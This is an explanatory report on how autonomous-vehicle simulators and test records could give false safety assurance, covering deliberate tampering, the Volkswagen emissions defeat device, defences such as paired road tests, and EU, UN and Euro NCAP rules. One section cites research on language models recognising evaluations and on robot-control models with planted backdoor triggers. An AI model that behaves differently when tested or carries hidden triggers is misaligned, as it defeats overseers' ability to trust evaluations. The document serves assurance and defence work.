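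## How a compromised simulator could produce false assurance

The previous sections assumed that the test record was true. If it listed a safe stop, the virtual car had stopped safely, and the open question was whether a real car would do the same. That assumption, premise 5 (true record), can fail by accident, as may have happened with the faulty collision detector in one version of CARLA. Someone can also make it fail deliberately to get a better result, and may find it easier to alter the simulated world than the record.

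### Three explanations for one test result

In the wet-road test from section 1, a real car travelling at 20 metres per second hits an obstacle 40 metres ahead. Suppose a report lists the car as stopping 11 metres short of the obstacle. That result could have three different causes.

The simulator may be wrong by accident, because an engineer forgot to change the tyre friction from its dry-road value. Alternatively, someone may have raised the friction on purpose, or left the simulator alone and changed a recorded collision into a stop. Or the simulator and the record may both be correct, but the driving software slows down when its inputs look like those of a test. At 15 metres per second, even a car with the correct wet-road friction of 0.4 stops in 29 metres, which is 11 metres short of the obstacle. (To say that software recognises a test means only that its output depends on some cue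 that separates tests from ordinary driving. It doesn't imply an intention.)

An accidental error in a simulator remains until someone measures the quantity it affects. A person who deliberately alters the simulator can change a value that nobody checks and restore it before an inspection. If the driving software detects tests and behaves differently during them, inspecting the simulator does not help because the fault is not in the simulator.

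Sharing the code between simulator and vehicle prevents none of this. A false friction value in the simulator leaves the driving software unchanged, so its hash still matches the one in the vehicle. The software issues the same commands as it would on the road for the same readings, but the simulator generates those readings using the wrong friction. Test recognition doesn't require a second program either. The single function π from section 2, which turns sensor readings into commands, can contain both a cautious and an ordinary way of driving and switch between them according to the readings. Premise 1 (same program) then still holds exactly.

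The software needs some cue to tell a test from ordinary driving, but real simulators differ from the road in many ways, and even a perfect one can run a recognisable set of tests. In an earlier example, cars met a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van ten times per million miles, which is about once every 4,000 hours at 25 miles per hour, so a car that meets one every two minutes is almost certainly in a test.

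Some software also has a legitimate reason to behave differently in a simulator. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, says that developers may need to adjust a system to fit the simulation environment but should justify each adjustment. An inspector who finds a "simulation mode" in the code therefore has to work out what it changes. The mode is harmless if it only switches to the simulated clock, but not if it increases the following distance.

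### Which parts of a test someone could alter

Singh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of security failure in a test. In the first, something harmful escapes, such as a command that reaches a powered machine. In the second, which they call evidentiary corruption, someone changes the test set-up or its record, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. This can happen without any change to the driving software. Their threat model covers four parts of the test.

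| Part affected | False conclusion | Check that would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as the road surface | The car stops in time | The same manoeuvre on a real track |
| Test inputs, meaning the scenarios that ran | The software handled the hard cases | Comparison with a list fixed beforehand |
| Measurements, such as the collision detector | The car hit nothing | Recalculation from the raw positions |
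| Stored evidence, such as logs and reports | Every test ended in a pass | An outside copy of the logs |

An employee may be able to edit a report, while a supplier can deliver an altered map or vehicle model, and an intruder with stolen credentials might reach everything. A report can mislead without containing a false entry. If 30 of 1,000 runs fail and the report omits them, the remaining 970 logs are authentic and show a pass rate of 100%. A complete, unaltered log can also mislead if someone has falsified the virtual road, because it accurately records a different test from the one intended.

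Developers often can't inspect the models their suppliers deliver. In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) compare five approaches to judging a simulation model's credibility. The group, which includes engineers from the carmakers Renault and Stellantis, found that the approaches rely largely on self-reported information and offer few ways to verify it independently, which it calls a significant weakness when the models come from outside suppliers. Suppliers also tend to deliver models in compiled form to protect their know-how, so a developer may be able to run a tyre model without being able to read its code. The paper is about credibility in general rather than sabotage, but a developer who can't verify a supplier's claims would also struggle to notice a deliberate change.

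World models are even harder to inspect. An engineer can look up the friction value in a conventional simulator, but what a world model has learned about wet roads is spread across its weights. Singh and colleagues point out that altered weights could corrupt the simulated world without any change to the software under test. They ask for a record of where the weights came from and for independent physical checks. For example, an engineer could have the model generate an emergency stop on a wet road and measure the deceleration in the images. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the tyres allow at most 3.9 metres per second squared, so a measurement of 7 would need an explanation.

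### The nearest documented case

A limited search of research papers found no documented case of a tampered driving simulator. This is weak evidence that tampering has not happened, because successful tampering looks like a good test result, and a company that discovered it might not publish the finding.

The closest known case involves engineering software. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* describes malware that attackers used in 2005, based on analysis by the security company SentinelOne. It was designed to introduce small, systematic errors into high-precision calculations, including simulations of physical processes. According to Security Affairs' *Fast16*, one of the most likely targets was LS-DYNA, which engineers use for crash simulations, among other things. In *Fast16 Malware*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls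 the malware almost certainly state-sponsored. SentinelOne has not identified the exact programs it was built to alter, so the results it may have falsified remain unknown.

The malware could also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine could have obtained the same wrong answer and taken the match as confirmation. A developer who reruns a suspicious driving test on another server in the same data centre could be misled in the same way if both servers are compromised.

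Academic work on attacking vehicle models offers less support for the threat. Patterson, Parmar and colleagues (2022), in *A White-Box Adversarial Attack Against a Digital Twin*, added random noise to the inputs of a neural network that monitors a vehicle's engine, transmission, fuel system and brakes. They conclude that an attacker could make the network classify a real anomaly as normal. But in their published example, the noise caused the network to classify a normal sequence as an anomaly, raising its anomaly score from 5.79 to 9.72. The study also tested a fault monitor rather than a driving simulator.

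### Why corruption has to hide every weak point

The weakest-support rule mentioned in section 2 also limits what an attacker can achieve. Singh and colleagues grade each type of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and count unclear evidence as absent. For a claim D, let Rel(D) be the types of evidence that the claim cannot do without, and let e(d) be the grade of type d. The support for the claim is then at most

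L(D) = the lowest e(d) among all d in Rel(D).

This limit rises only if the support with the lowest grade improves, and if two supports share the lowest grade, both have to improve. Because the rule sets only an upper limit, strong grades throughout do not prove that the vehicle is safe. The grades are also not probabilities.

In their driving example, someone concludes that the software is safe on city streets because it had a high success rate in closed-loop CARLA tests. The developer can control the scenarios precisely and move them between tools, so control and portability get strong grades. The sensor data and the simulated surroundings get a moderate grade. Timing and transfer to the road get weak grades because nobody has measured the timing of the vehicle's hardware or compared the results with road drives. The claim about city streets is therefore weak too.

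The same tests can support a narrower claim more strongly. The claim that this software handled these recorded scenarios can be strong if the records are complete, because it doesn't extend to behaviour on the road. The claim that the same set-up will catch regressions in later releases also needs reproducibility, which is only moderate if the developer hasn't kept every version and asset. All these grades are the researchers' judgements about a hypothetical set-up, not measurements of CARLA.

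Suppose someone now forges evidence to support the claim about city streets.

| Type of evidence | Honest grade | Forged timing records | Forged timing and road comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over scenarios | strong | strong | strong |
| Sensor data and surroundings | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Timing | weak | strong | strong |
| Transfer to the road | weak | weak | strong |
| Limit on the claim | weak | weak | moderate |

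Forging timing records alone would leave the claim rated weak, because the road comparisons needed to show transfer would still be missing. Hiding both weaknesses would raise the rating only to moderate. Faking better sensor data would not raise it unless the forger also dealt with timing and transfer.

Tampering is more likely to create false assurance when a claim has good evidence, because visible gaps would already limit the claim. Suppose all the evidence is strong, and someone then changes the friction value. The support for the vehicle physics becomes weak, but the records still show it as strong, and no other gap limits the claim. An intruder can also falsify several types of evidence in one break-in if the same server holds the timing logs and the road comparisons.

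The rule also depends on an honest choice of Rel(D), the list of necessary evidence. Someone who leaves timing off that list no longer has to forge the timing evidence. Singh and colleagues treat this omission as corruption of the argument rather than of the evidence, and rely on reviewers to check the scope of the claim. A manager who reads only the headline pass rate is not applying the rule.

A developer can legitimately change the vehicle so that the safety claim no longer depends on weak evidence. If a separate onboard system can stop the car whatever the planner does, the claim may depend on that system instead of on the planner's perception. The developer then needs evidence about that system's sensing, timing and brakes. If the system and the planner share a camera, a false image could still cause both to fail.

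### Volkswagen's emissions software

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, certain Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesels sold to the public contained software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. Drawing on the EPA's account, Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

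In an emissions laboratory, a car runs on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that stands in for the road. This resembles a vehicle-in-the-loop test, since the computer, engine and exhaust are all real. The car also ran the same software in the laboratory as it did for customers, and the laboratory could record its emissions correctly. More realistic hardware and more secure records would not have exposed the software, because the car's emissions were in fact low during the test.

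Road measurements exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation hired researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment on routes in California, according to its *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* One of the cars also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested in a laboratory, which made this in effect a paired test. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much.

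According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, the ICCT's original aim was to use American diesels to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, not to look for cheating. The team ran the tests between March and May 2013, and Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) delivered the report a year later. Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception to California's air regulator on 3 September 2015. The road measurements showed a large discrepancy but couldn't by themselves establish its cause, because a defective part or a steep route can also raise emissions.

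In response to the discovery, the EPA told manufacturers it was adding evaluations to look for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The West Virginia laboratory also applied the paired method to Fiat Chrysler. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder tested five of its Jeep and Ram diesels both on rollers and on the road.

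### Whether learned models recognise tests

At Volkswagen, people installed the switch, but a learned model might acquire one without anybody writing it. Some evidence suggests that language models can tell tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models sort transcripts into the two groups. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. This doesn't show that models behave better in tests. Driving models clearly receive enough information to tell simulation from reality, but the network that failed only in simulation on the harder indoor course drove worse in the simulator than in reality. The nearest evidence from robotics concerns behaviour that researchers planted. Singh and colleagues cite BadVLA, a study of robot-control models with a hidden trigger,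 such as a particular object coming into view. The models could still perform their ordinary tasks well but deviated when the trigger appeared. Those experiments took place in simulation, and none of this evidence shows that a driving model has learned by itself to drive more safely in tests.

### What each defence would detect

Most of the available defences can expose an altered simulator or record, but only tests on the road address all three causes.

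| Defence | Accidental error | Altered simulator or record | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and hashed files | no | yes, if the change came after signing | no |
| Independent rerun | only in a different simulator | yes, if it starts from a clean copy | rarely |
| Planted faults | yes, if engineers know the real result | often | no |
| Outside custody of logs | no | only changes made after delivery | no |
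| Surprise paired tests on the road | yes | yes | yes, if the software can't recognise them |

#### Signed and hashed files

A hash reveals that a file has changed, and a digital signature also shows who approved it. To protect a simulated test, a developer has to hash the maps, vehicle parameters, world-model weights and adapters as well as the driving software. The developer also needs proof that the computer loaded the approved files for that test. But neither hashes nor signatures can show that the contents were correct. If an engineer signs a vehicle model that contains the wrong friction value, the signature will still be valid. Singh and colleagues add that a signed file may have been malicious before anyone signed it.

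Signatures mainly protect a developer against outsiders. They do little to protect the public against a dishonest developer, who holds the signing key.

#### Independent reruns

In an independent rerun, someone else repeats the tests and compares the results with the record. The Fast16 case shows that the reviewer needs different computers on a different network and a copy of the simulator obtained directly from its supplier. If the supplier's copy was already compromised, the rerun will reproduce the error, and only a different simulator or a real test can reveal it. The 2020 technical notes warn against assuming that failures are independent and recommend using experimental data to judge how correlated they are.

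Tampering with test results is easier to detect when the simulator is more repeatable. Suppose someone has changed 30 failures to passes in a record of 1,000 tests. If 1% of verdicts normally change between runs, a rerun will disagree with the record in about 39 tests instead of the expected 10, which is far more than chance would explain. If 20% normally change, the rerun will disagree in about 218 tests instead of 200. That number varies by about 13 through chance alone, so a reviewer would have no clear reason for suspicion.

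#### Planted faults

Engineers can also check the testing process by planting faults it should report. They might use a version of the driving software that brakes too late, or a scenario in which a collision is unavoidable. Twenty planted collisions have a 99% chance of exposing an altered collision detector that fails to report one collision in five, but only an 18% chance if it fails to report one in 100. Singh and colleagues suggest testing safety monitors in a similar way, and counting needless interventions as well as missed ones.

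Engineers can expose a false simulated world only if the expected result comes from outside the simulator. In the wet-road example, they may know from track tests that a car can't stop from 20 metres per second within 40 metres. They can then include that stop as a test the car must fail. If the simulator shows the car stopping in time, something is wrong, whether by accident or design. The people who run the tests should not know which ones contain planted faults, because they could leave those results alone and falsify the rest.

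Planted faults can show whether reviewers would notice if the driving software recognised tests and behaved differently in them, though not whether the actual software does so. An engineer could prepare a version that keeps a larger following distance in simulation than on the road, and give it to the review team without warning. If the team approves that version, the team's approval of the actual software is weak evidence that the software drives the same way on the road.

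#### Outside custody of logs

An independent organisation can receive each log as the simulator produces it. If every entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, and the organisation holds the latest hash, nobody can delete or change an entry without breaking the chain. Singh and colleagues combine this with a test plan registered in advance, separate roles and an archive of rejected runs. In the earlier example, a plan for 1,000 runs would reveal the 30 missing failures, because the archive would contain only 970 logs.

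Keeping a simulator's records in outside custody preserves whatever it recorded, whether or not it is true. An outside archive of Volkswagen's laboratory results would have contained genuine measurements of cars with their emissions controls fully on, which was not how the cars ran on the road.

#### Surprise paired tests

In a surprise paired test, an outside tester takes a vehicle from ordinary service and chooses the test situations without telling the developer. The tester then runs the same software release through the same situations in the simulator. The simulator and its record can't affect what the real vehicle does, so a false result from any of the three causes can show up as a difference between the simulated and real behaviour.

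The discrepancy alone does not identify the cause, as the long delay before Volkswagen's admission shows. Checking hashes and rerunning the simulation can help show whether someone altered the simulator or the record. The tester can also replay the sensor readings from the road drive to the software on a test bench. If the software repeatedly issues different commands from those it issued on the road, it is reacting to something other than the readings, such as a setting or the clock. If it issues the same commands, the simulated readings must have differed from the real ones, but the tester still has to find out whether the software made a modelling error worse or used the difference to detect the simulation.

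Emissions are relatively easy to check in this way because an engine produces them on every drive. Some driving habits are just as easy to check. Suppose the software keeps a gap of 2.0 seconds in simulation and 1.5 seconds on the road, and the gap varies between drives with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. With ten drives of each kind, the difference is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the software behaves differently in only one of every 10,000 hazardous encounters, a tester who stages 100 surprise encounters has a 99% chance of missing it.

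## What regulators and standards require of a simulator

A surprise paired test needs an outsider with access to both the vehicle and the simulator. Regulators and car-rating organisations are the most likely to get that access, but their rules mostly rely on a less direct method, the credibility assessment. The developer documents why the simulator is good enough for the particular claim it supports, and an authority checks the documents.

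### Credibility assessment, step by step

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, covers this procedure in Part 4 of Annex III. The example here is the claim that a car travelling at any speed up to 50 kilometres per hour will stop for an adult crossing the street ahead of it.

The manufacturer first states what the simulator is for, in enough detail to be checked. For pedestrian safety tests, the statement gives the car's speed range, the pedestrian's size and walking speed, the weather and the light. The manufacturer also considers how badly someone could be hurt if the simulator were wrong, and how much the safety case depends on its results. These two factors determine whether the simulator needs a full assessment or none, and the assessor decides the cases in between. A simulator that supports a claim about pedestrian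 collisions needs the full assessment.

Next, the manufacturer describes the models and their assumptions. Suppose the simulated car detects the pedestrian 25 metres ahead, its brakes take hold 0.3 seconds later, and it then slows at 7 metres per second squared. From 50 kilometres per hour, it travels 4.2 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, so it stops 7 metres short of the pedestrian. The manufacturer must document the data behind such figures and how engineers calibrated the models to fit them. If an outside supplier provided the brake model, the manufacturer must also explain why it trusts that model.

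Verification means checking that the program solves its own equations correctly, whether or not they describe a real street. Engineers can compare the simulated braking distance with the equations' exact solution, 13.8 metres. If the simulator advances in steps of a twentieth of a second and moves the car at the speed it has at the end of each step, the braking distance comes out 35 centimetres too short. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the error is 7 centimetres. The manufacturer must estimate such errors and keep them too small to affect the comparison with real tests.

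Engineers also vary the inputs to find out which affect the margin most. A 10% longer brake delay reduces the margin by 0.4 metres, 10% weaker braking by 1.5 metres, and a 10% shorter detection distance by 2.5 metres. They should therefore measure the detection distance most carefully.

Validation compares the simulator with the real car. Suppose engineers carry out 30 stops for a moving dummy on a track, at 20 to 50 kilometres per hour, and simulate the same 30 stops. On average, the real car stops half a metre closer to the dummy than the simulated one, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The manufacturer sets the tolerance for this difference but has to justify it for the purpose of the test. An error of half a metre matters much more when the car stops 30 centimetres short of the dummy than when it stops 7 metres short.

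The remaining uncertainty determines how much safety margin the simulated results need. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a margin of 1.5 metres covers 95% of them, so the manufacturer might count a simulated stop as a pass only if the car has at least 1.5 metres to spare. Covering 99.9% requires a margin of 2.4 metres, and 30 stops are too few to show that the normal distribution holds for such rare errors.

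This evidence applies to one version of the simulator. The manufacturer must store every version used to produce certification data, trace each result to its set-up, and describe the changes in each new release. If engineers replace the camera model, the 30 stops are weak evidence about the new detection distances until someone repeats the comparison.

Finally, the assessment limits the simulator to the range of uses that the evidence supports. At 60 kilometres per hour, the simulated car needs 24.8 metres to stop, which leaves 16 centimetres. With the half-metre error that was harmless at 50, the real car would hit the dummy even though the simulated car stops in time. Daytime tests with an adult dummy also don't support claims about children or night driving. The regulation is not entirely clear here, because it also expects manufacturers to choose validation scenarios so that the simulator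 performs the same way outside them. It doesn't explain how a manufacturer could show that.

### What the European Union requires

The regulation covers driverless vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between hubs, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer sets out its case for the simulator in a "simulation handbook". A national type-approval authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the evidence.

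Simulation cannot replace the physical tests in the regulation. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, as far as they are relevant to where the vehicle will operate. These tests include lane keeping, a car cutting in, and a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 kilometres per hour. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road. If the driving system needs modifying for a test, the manufacturer must document the change and any effect on the result, which gives assessors some protection against a harmful test mode.

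Manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety case, particularly for situations that are hard to stage, but they must show that its results correlate with physical tests. For this purpose, the European Commission also refers to older conditions for virtual testing of vehicles in general. According to *Conditions for the Use of Virtual Testing Methods*, the manufacturer supplies the mathematical model, which must reflect the complexity of what it represents.

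Part 4 sets no numerical tolerance. The manufacturer chooses the measures of agreement and the threshold, and the authority judges whether those choices are justified. If a simulator has random elements, the spread of its results must be known and it must be possible to repeat a run exactly. The CARLA set-up in which none of 220 scenarios repeated exactly would have had difficulty meeting the repeatability requirement.

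The handbook must come with the matching release of the simulator and the data produced with it. The manufacturer must also document the data it used for validation, but Part 4 does not expressly require it to submit each raw track measurement with the corresponding simulated result. An authority that receives only an average might therefore miss a few cases where the simulation matched the track very poorly.

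When the simulator changes, the manufacturer must record the change and its internal review, and keep the handbook up to date. Part 4 lists no change that automatically requires new track tests, and it allows earlier assessment results to carry over. The regulation defines an identification number for the driving software relevant to the approval. The assessor also checks that the manufacturer's certificate for software updates covers the driving system.

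The comparison with reality continues after approval. The manufacturer must notify the authorities of serious collisions without delay. It must also report every year that the vehicles' performance in service is consistent with what it and the authority found before the vehicles went on sale. If simulation had predicted one emergency stop per 1,000 kilometres and the fleet made five, the manufacturer would have to explain the difference, but the public would already have been exposed to the error.

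The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March but left Part 4 unchanged. It adds safety requirements and test scenarios for automated valet parking, including a maximum speed of 30 kilometres per hour. It is a step towards allowing unlimited sales of cars with this feature, which the existing scheme limits to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The same simulator rules will therefore apply to far more vehicles. The amendment also extends safety-management duties to any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the driving system.

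### The United Nations regulation

Many countries base their vehicle rules on regulations negotiated at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which has members and participants well beyond Europe. UNECE first drew up guidelines on safety requirements, assessments and test methods for automated driving. A July 2024 draft proposed turning these guidelines into provisions on the credibility of manufacturers' virtual testing, according to *ADS* (2024), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

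UNECE's vehicle forum adopted UN Regulation 185 in June 2026. According to UN News (2026), the driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate its design and validation through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a parallel draft for a global technical regulation, under which manufacturers must show that all three methods are credible, not just simulation. This is sensible because a track test can also mislead, for instance if the dummy reflects radar differently from a person.

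Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote, but the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object by the end of January 2027.

According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass marks. This probably leaves the manufacturer to argue how closely its simulator has to match reality, as in the EU, so it matters how competent the authority is required to be. When Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive an approval from another country,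 the United Kingdom's representative said they apply only to the authority that grants it. Since the treaty provides for mutual recognition of approvals, a weak assessment in one country could affect several others.

Some details are still developing. Under a June 2026 proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. UNECE's experts are also writing guidance on interpreting the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* lists simulation credibility among its subjects and sets the legal text beside explanations and examples. The examples could do more than the rules' general wording to narrow differences between authorities.

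The United Nations regulation on driver assistance, under which a human remains responsible for the car, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. The annex has almost the same title as Part 4 of the EU rules.

### Euro NCAP's random checks

Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety stars, accepts simulated results for some of its ratings. It is not a regulator, and the systems it rates mostly help a human driver, for example by braking for a pedestrian. But it compares simulated results with its own physical tests, a step the EU's rules leave optional.

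Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) requires carmakers to first compare their simulator with physical tests, and to submit a file describing the simulation, its models and the sensors. Carmakers measure how closely the simulated and physical results agree using a standard ISO score and performance indicators from Euro NCAP's scripts, so they can't choose whichever measure makes their simulator look best.

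The carmaker then predicts the results across a grid of test conditions. Each cell might represent one combination of car speed and pedestrian position. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, receives the carmaker's virtual test data for them, and runs the same tests physically itself, so it has both a virtual and a physical result for each cell it picked.

The more cells Euro NCAP tests, the more likely it is to find a wrong prediction. If a tenth of a carmaker's predictions are wrong, ten random cells have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If one prediction in 100 is wrong, the chance is only 10%. Random selection still discourages a carmaker from tuning its simulator to a few known tests, because any cell might be chosen.

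### The United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no authority has to approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. The global technical regulation is meant to work under both this system and Europe's. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the American representative said at a meeting in January 2026 that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment. Publishing the draft would not require any developer to validate a simulator.

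Federal regulators can ask about simulation after something has gone wrong, as NHTSA did in the school-bus case. That request concerned one suspected defect, so it does not show whether federal or Californian rules require developers to validate their simulators beforehand.

### Whether declared credibility is enough

Two manufacturers could both follow Part 4 and choose very different tolerances for the pedestrian stop, such as half a metre and two metres. The regulation gives no number, so the authority would have to decide whether each justification was good enough. Barbedienne and colleagues call the EU regulation a useful baseline but criticise it as general and qualitative, written for certification rather than scientific rigour. They also criticise reliance on self-reported information, but mainly in other credibility frameworks, such as those from NASA and industry groups.

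They also argue that credible models may not make a credible simulator when combined. In the pedestrian example, suppose one supplier has validated the brake model for decelerations up to 5 metres per second squared, and another has validated the camera model. When engineers connect the two, the camera model detects the pedestrian late, and the driving software commands a deceleration of 7. Both suppliers described their models accurately, but nobody has checked the brake model at that value, so the simulator's stopping distance is unvalidated. Small errors that are acceptable in each model can also add up, as in the earlier example of three two-metre tolerances.

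According to Barbedienne and his co-authors, none of the five frameworks they reviewed has a systematic way to deal with this. Measurements for the complete system often don't exist early in a project, and suppliers may be unable to share their test data. The researchers therefore looked for ways to identify which models most influence the final result. Changing one input at a time, as in the pedestrian example, takes only 21 runs for 20 inputs, but it doesn't show how inputs interact. Repeating this from ten random starting points takes 210 runs and gives some indication of interactions, but it still ranks individual inputs rather than complete models.

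The researchers' most promising idea is to replace one model at a time with a cruder version. If a crude tyre model moves the stopping point by only 5 centimetres, the claim about the pedestrian hardly depends on the details of the tyres, but a shift of 3 metres means the tyre model needs careful physical checks. They caution that nobody has yet made this an established method for simulators.

Witnessed physical tests would answer much of this criticism. When a real car stops for a dummy, its camera, computer, brakes and tyres work together, so comparing that stop with a simulated one tests the whole combination, whoever supplied the models. The witness also doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's account of the physical result.

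The EU rules make only part of this compulsory. A manufacturer may validate separate models, groups of models, the integrated simulator, or a combination of these. The authority may carry out physical tests of the complete simulator but doesn't have to. The tests it must conduct or witness are tests of the vehicle, and they check the simulator only if someone simulates the same tests and compares the results. This comparison would be easy to add because the authority already has to record its test parameters precisely enough for others to repeat the set-up.

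The EU rules also require a manufacturer to hold a safety management system certificate, valid for at most three years, and to show that independent internal audits take place regularly. Audits can reveal that a company has no process for tracking simulator versions, or doesn't follow the one it has. They are less likely to reveal a wrong friction value or tampered evidence, because the paperwork may be in order in both cases.

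Euro NCAP's random checks come closest to the witnessed comparison that would answer the critics, but they cover only situations that a test team can stage with dummies and soft targets. For the rare or dangerous situations that developers most need to simulate, an authority usually has no physical result to compare with the simulated one. It can only test similar, safer situations and judge how far the agreement between simulated and physical results extends.

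### The call for published figures

A simulation handbook goes to the approval authority, but the EU's rules on virtual toolchains don't require anyone to publish it. So passengers, other road users and independent researchers can't see how well an approved vehicle's simulator performed. When she announced Waabi's 99.7% score in March 2025, Urtasun argued that public trust requires clear, measurable standards for simulators, just as for vehicles, and that every developer that relies on simulation should be able to show publicly how realistic it is.

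According to Axios, other developers had not published comparable scores by February 2026. Engineers at NVIDIA and Volvo Cars have published paired comparisons, but these cover only a few kinds of driving and use different measures. The Volvo Cars study also came out before Waabi's call.

Waabi has an interest in a standard based on a measure it chose and already scores highly on. That doesn't make disclosure a bad idea, but a bare percentage could mislead even if every company calculated it the same way. Suppose developer A's simulator scores 99.8% on highways and 98.0% in cities, while developer B's scores 99.9% and 98.5%. B's simulator is better in both settings, but if 95% of A's tests are on highways and only half of B's are, A will publish the higher overall figure, 99.7% compared with 99.2%.

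A fair comparison would need a common formula and a common set of situations chosen by someone other than the developer. Euro NCAP, an outside body, does this for crash avoidance with its scripts and random cells. A similar scheme for driverless vehicles could keep the simulators' code and the developers' own test data confidential, since the outside body would need only the simulated result for each situation it chose.
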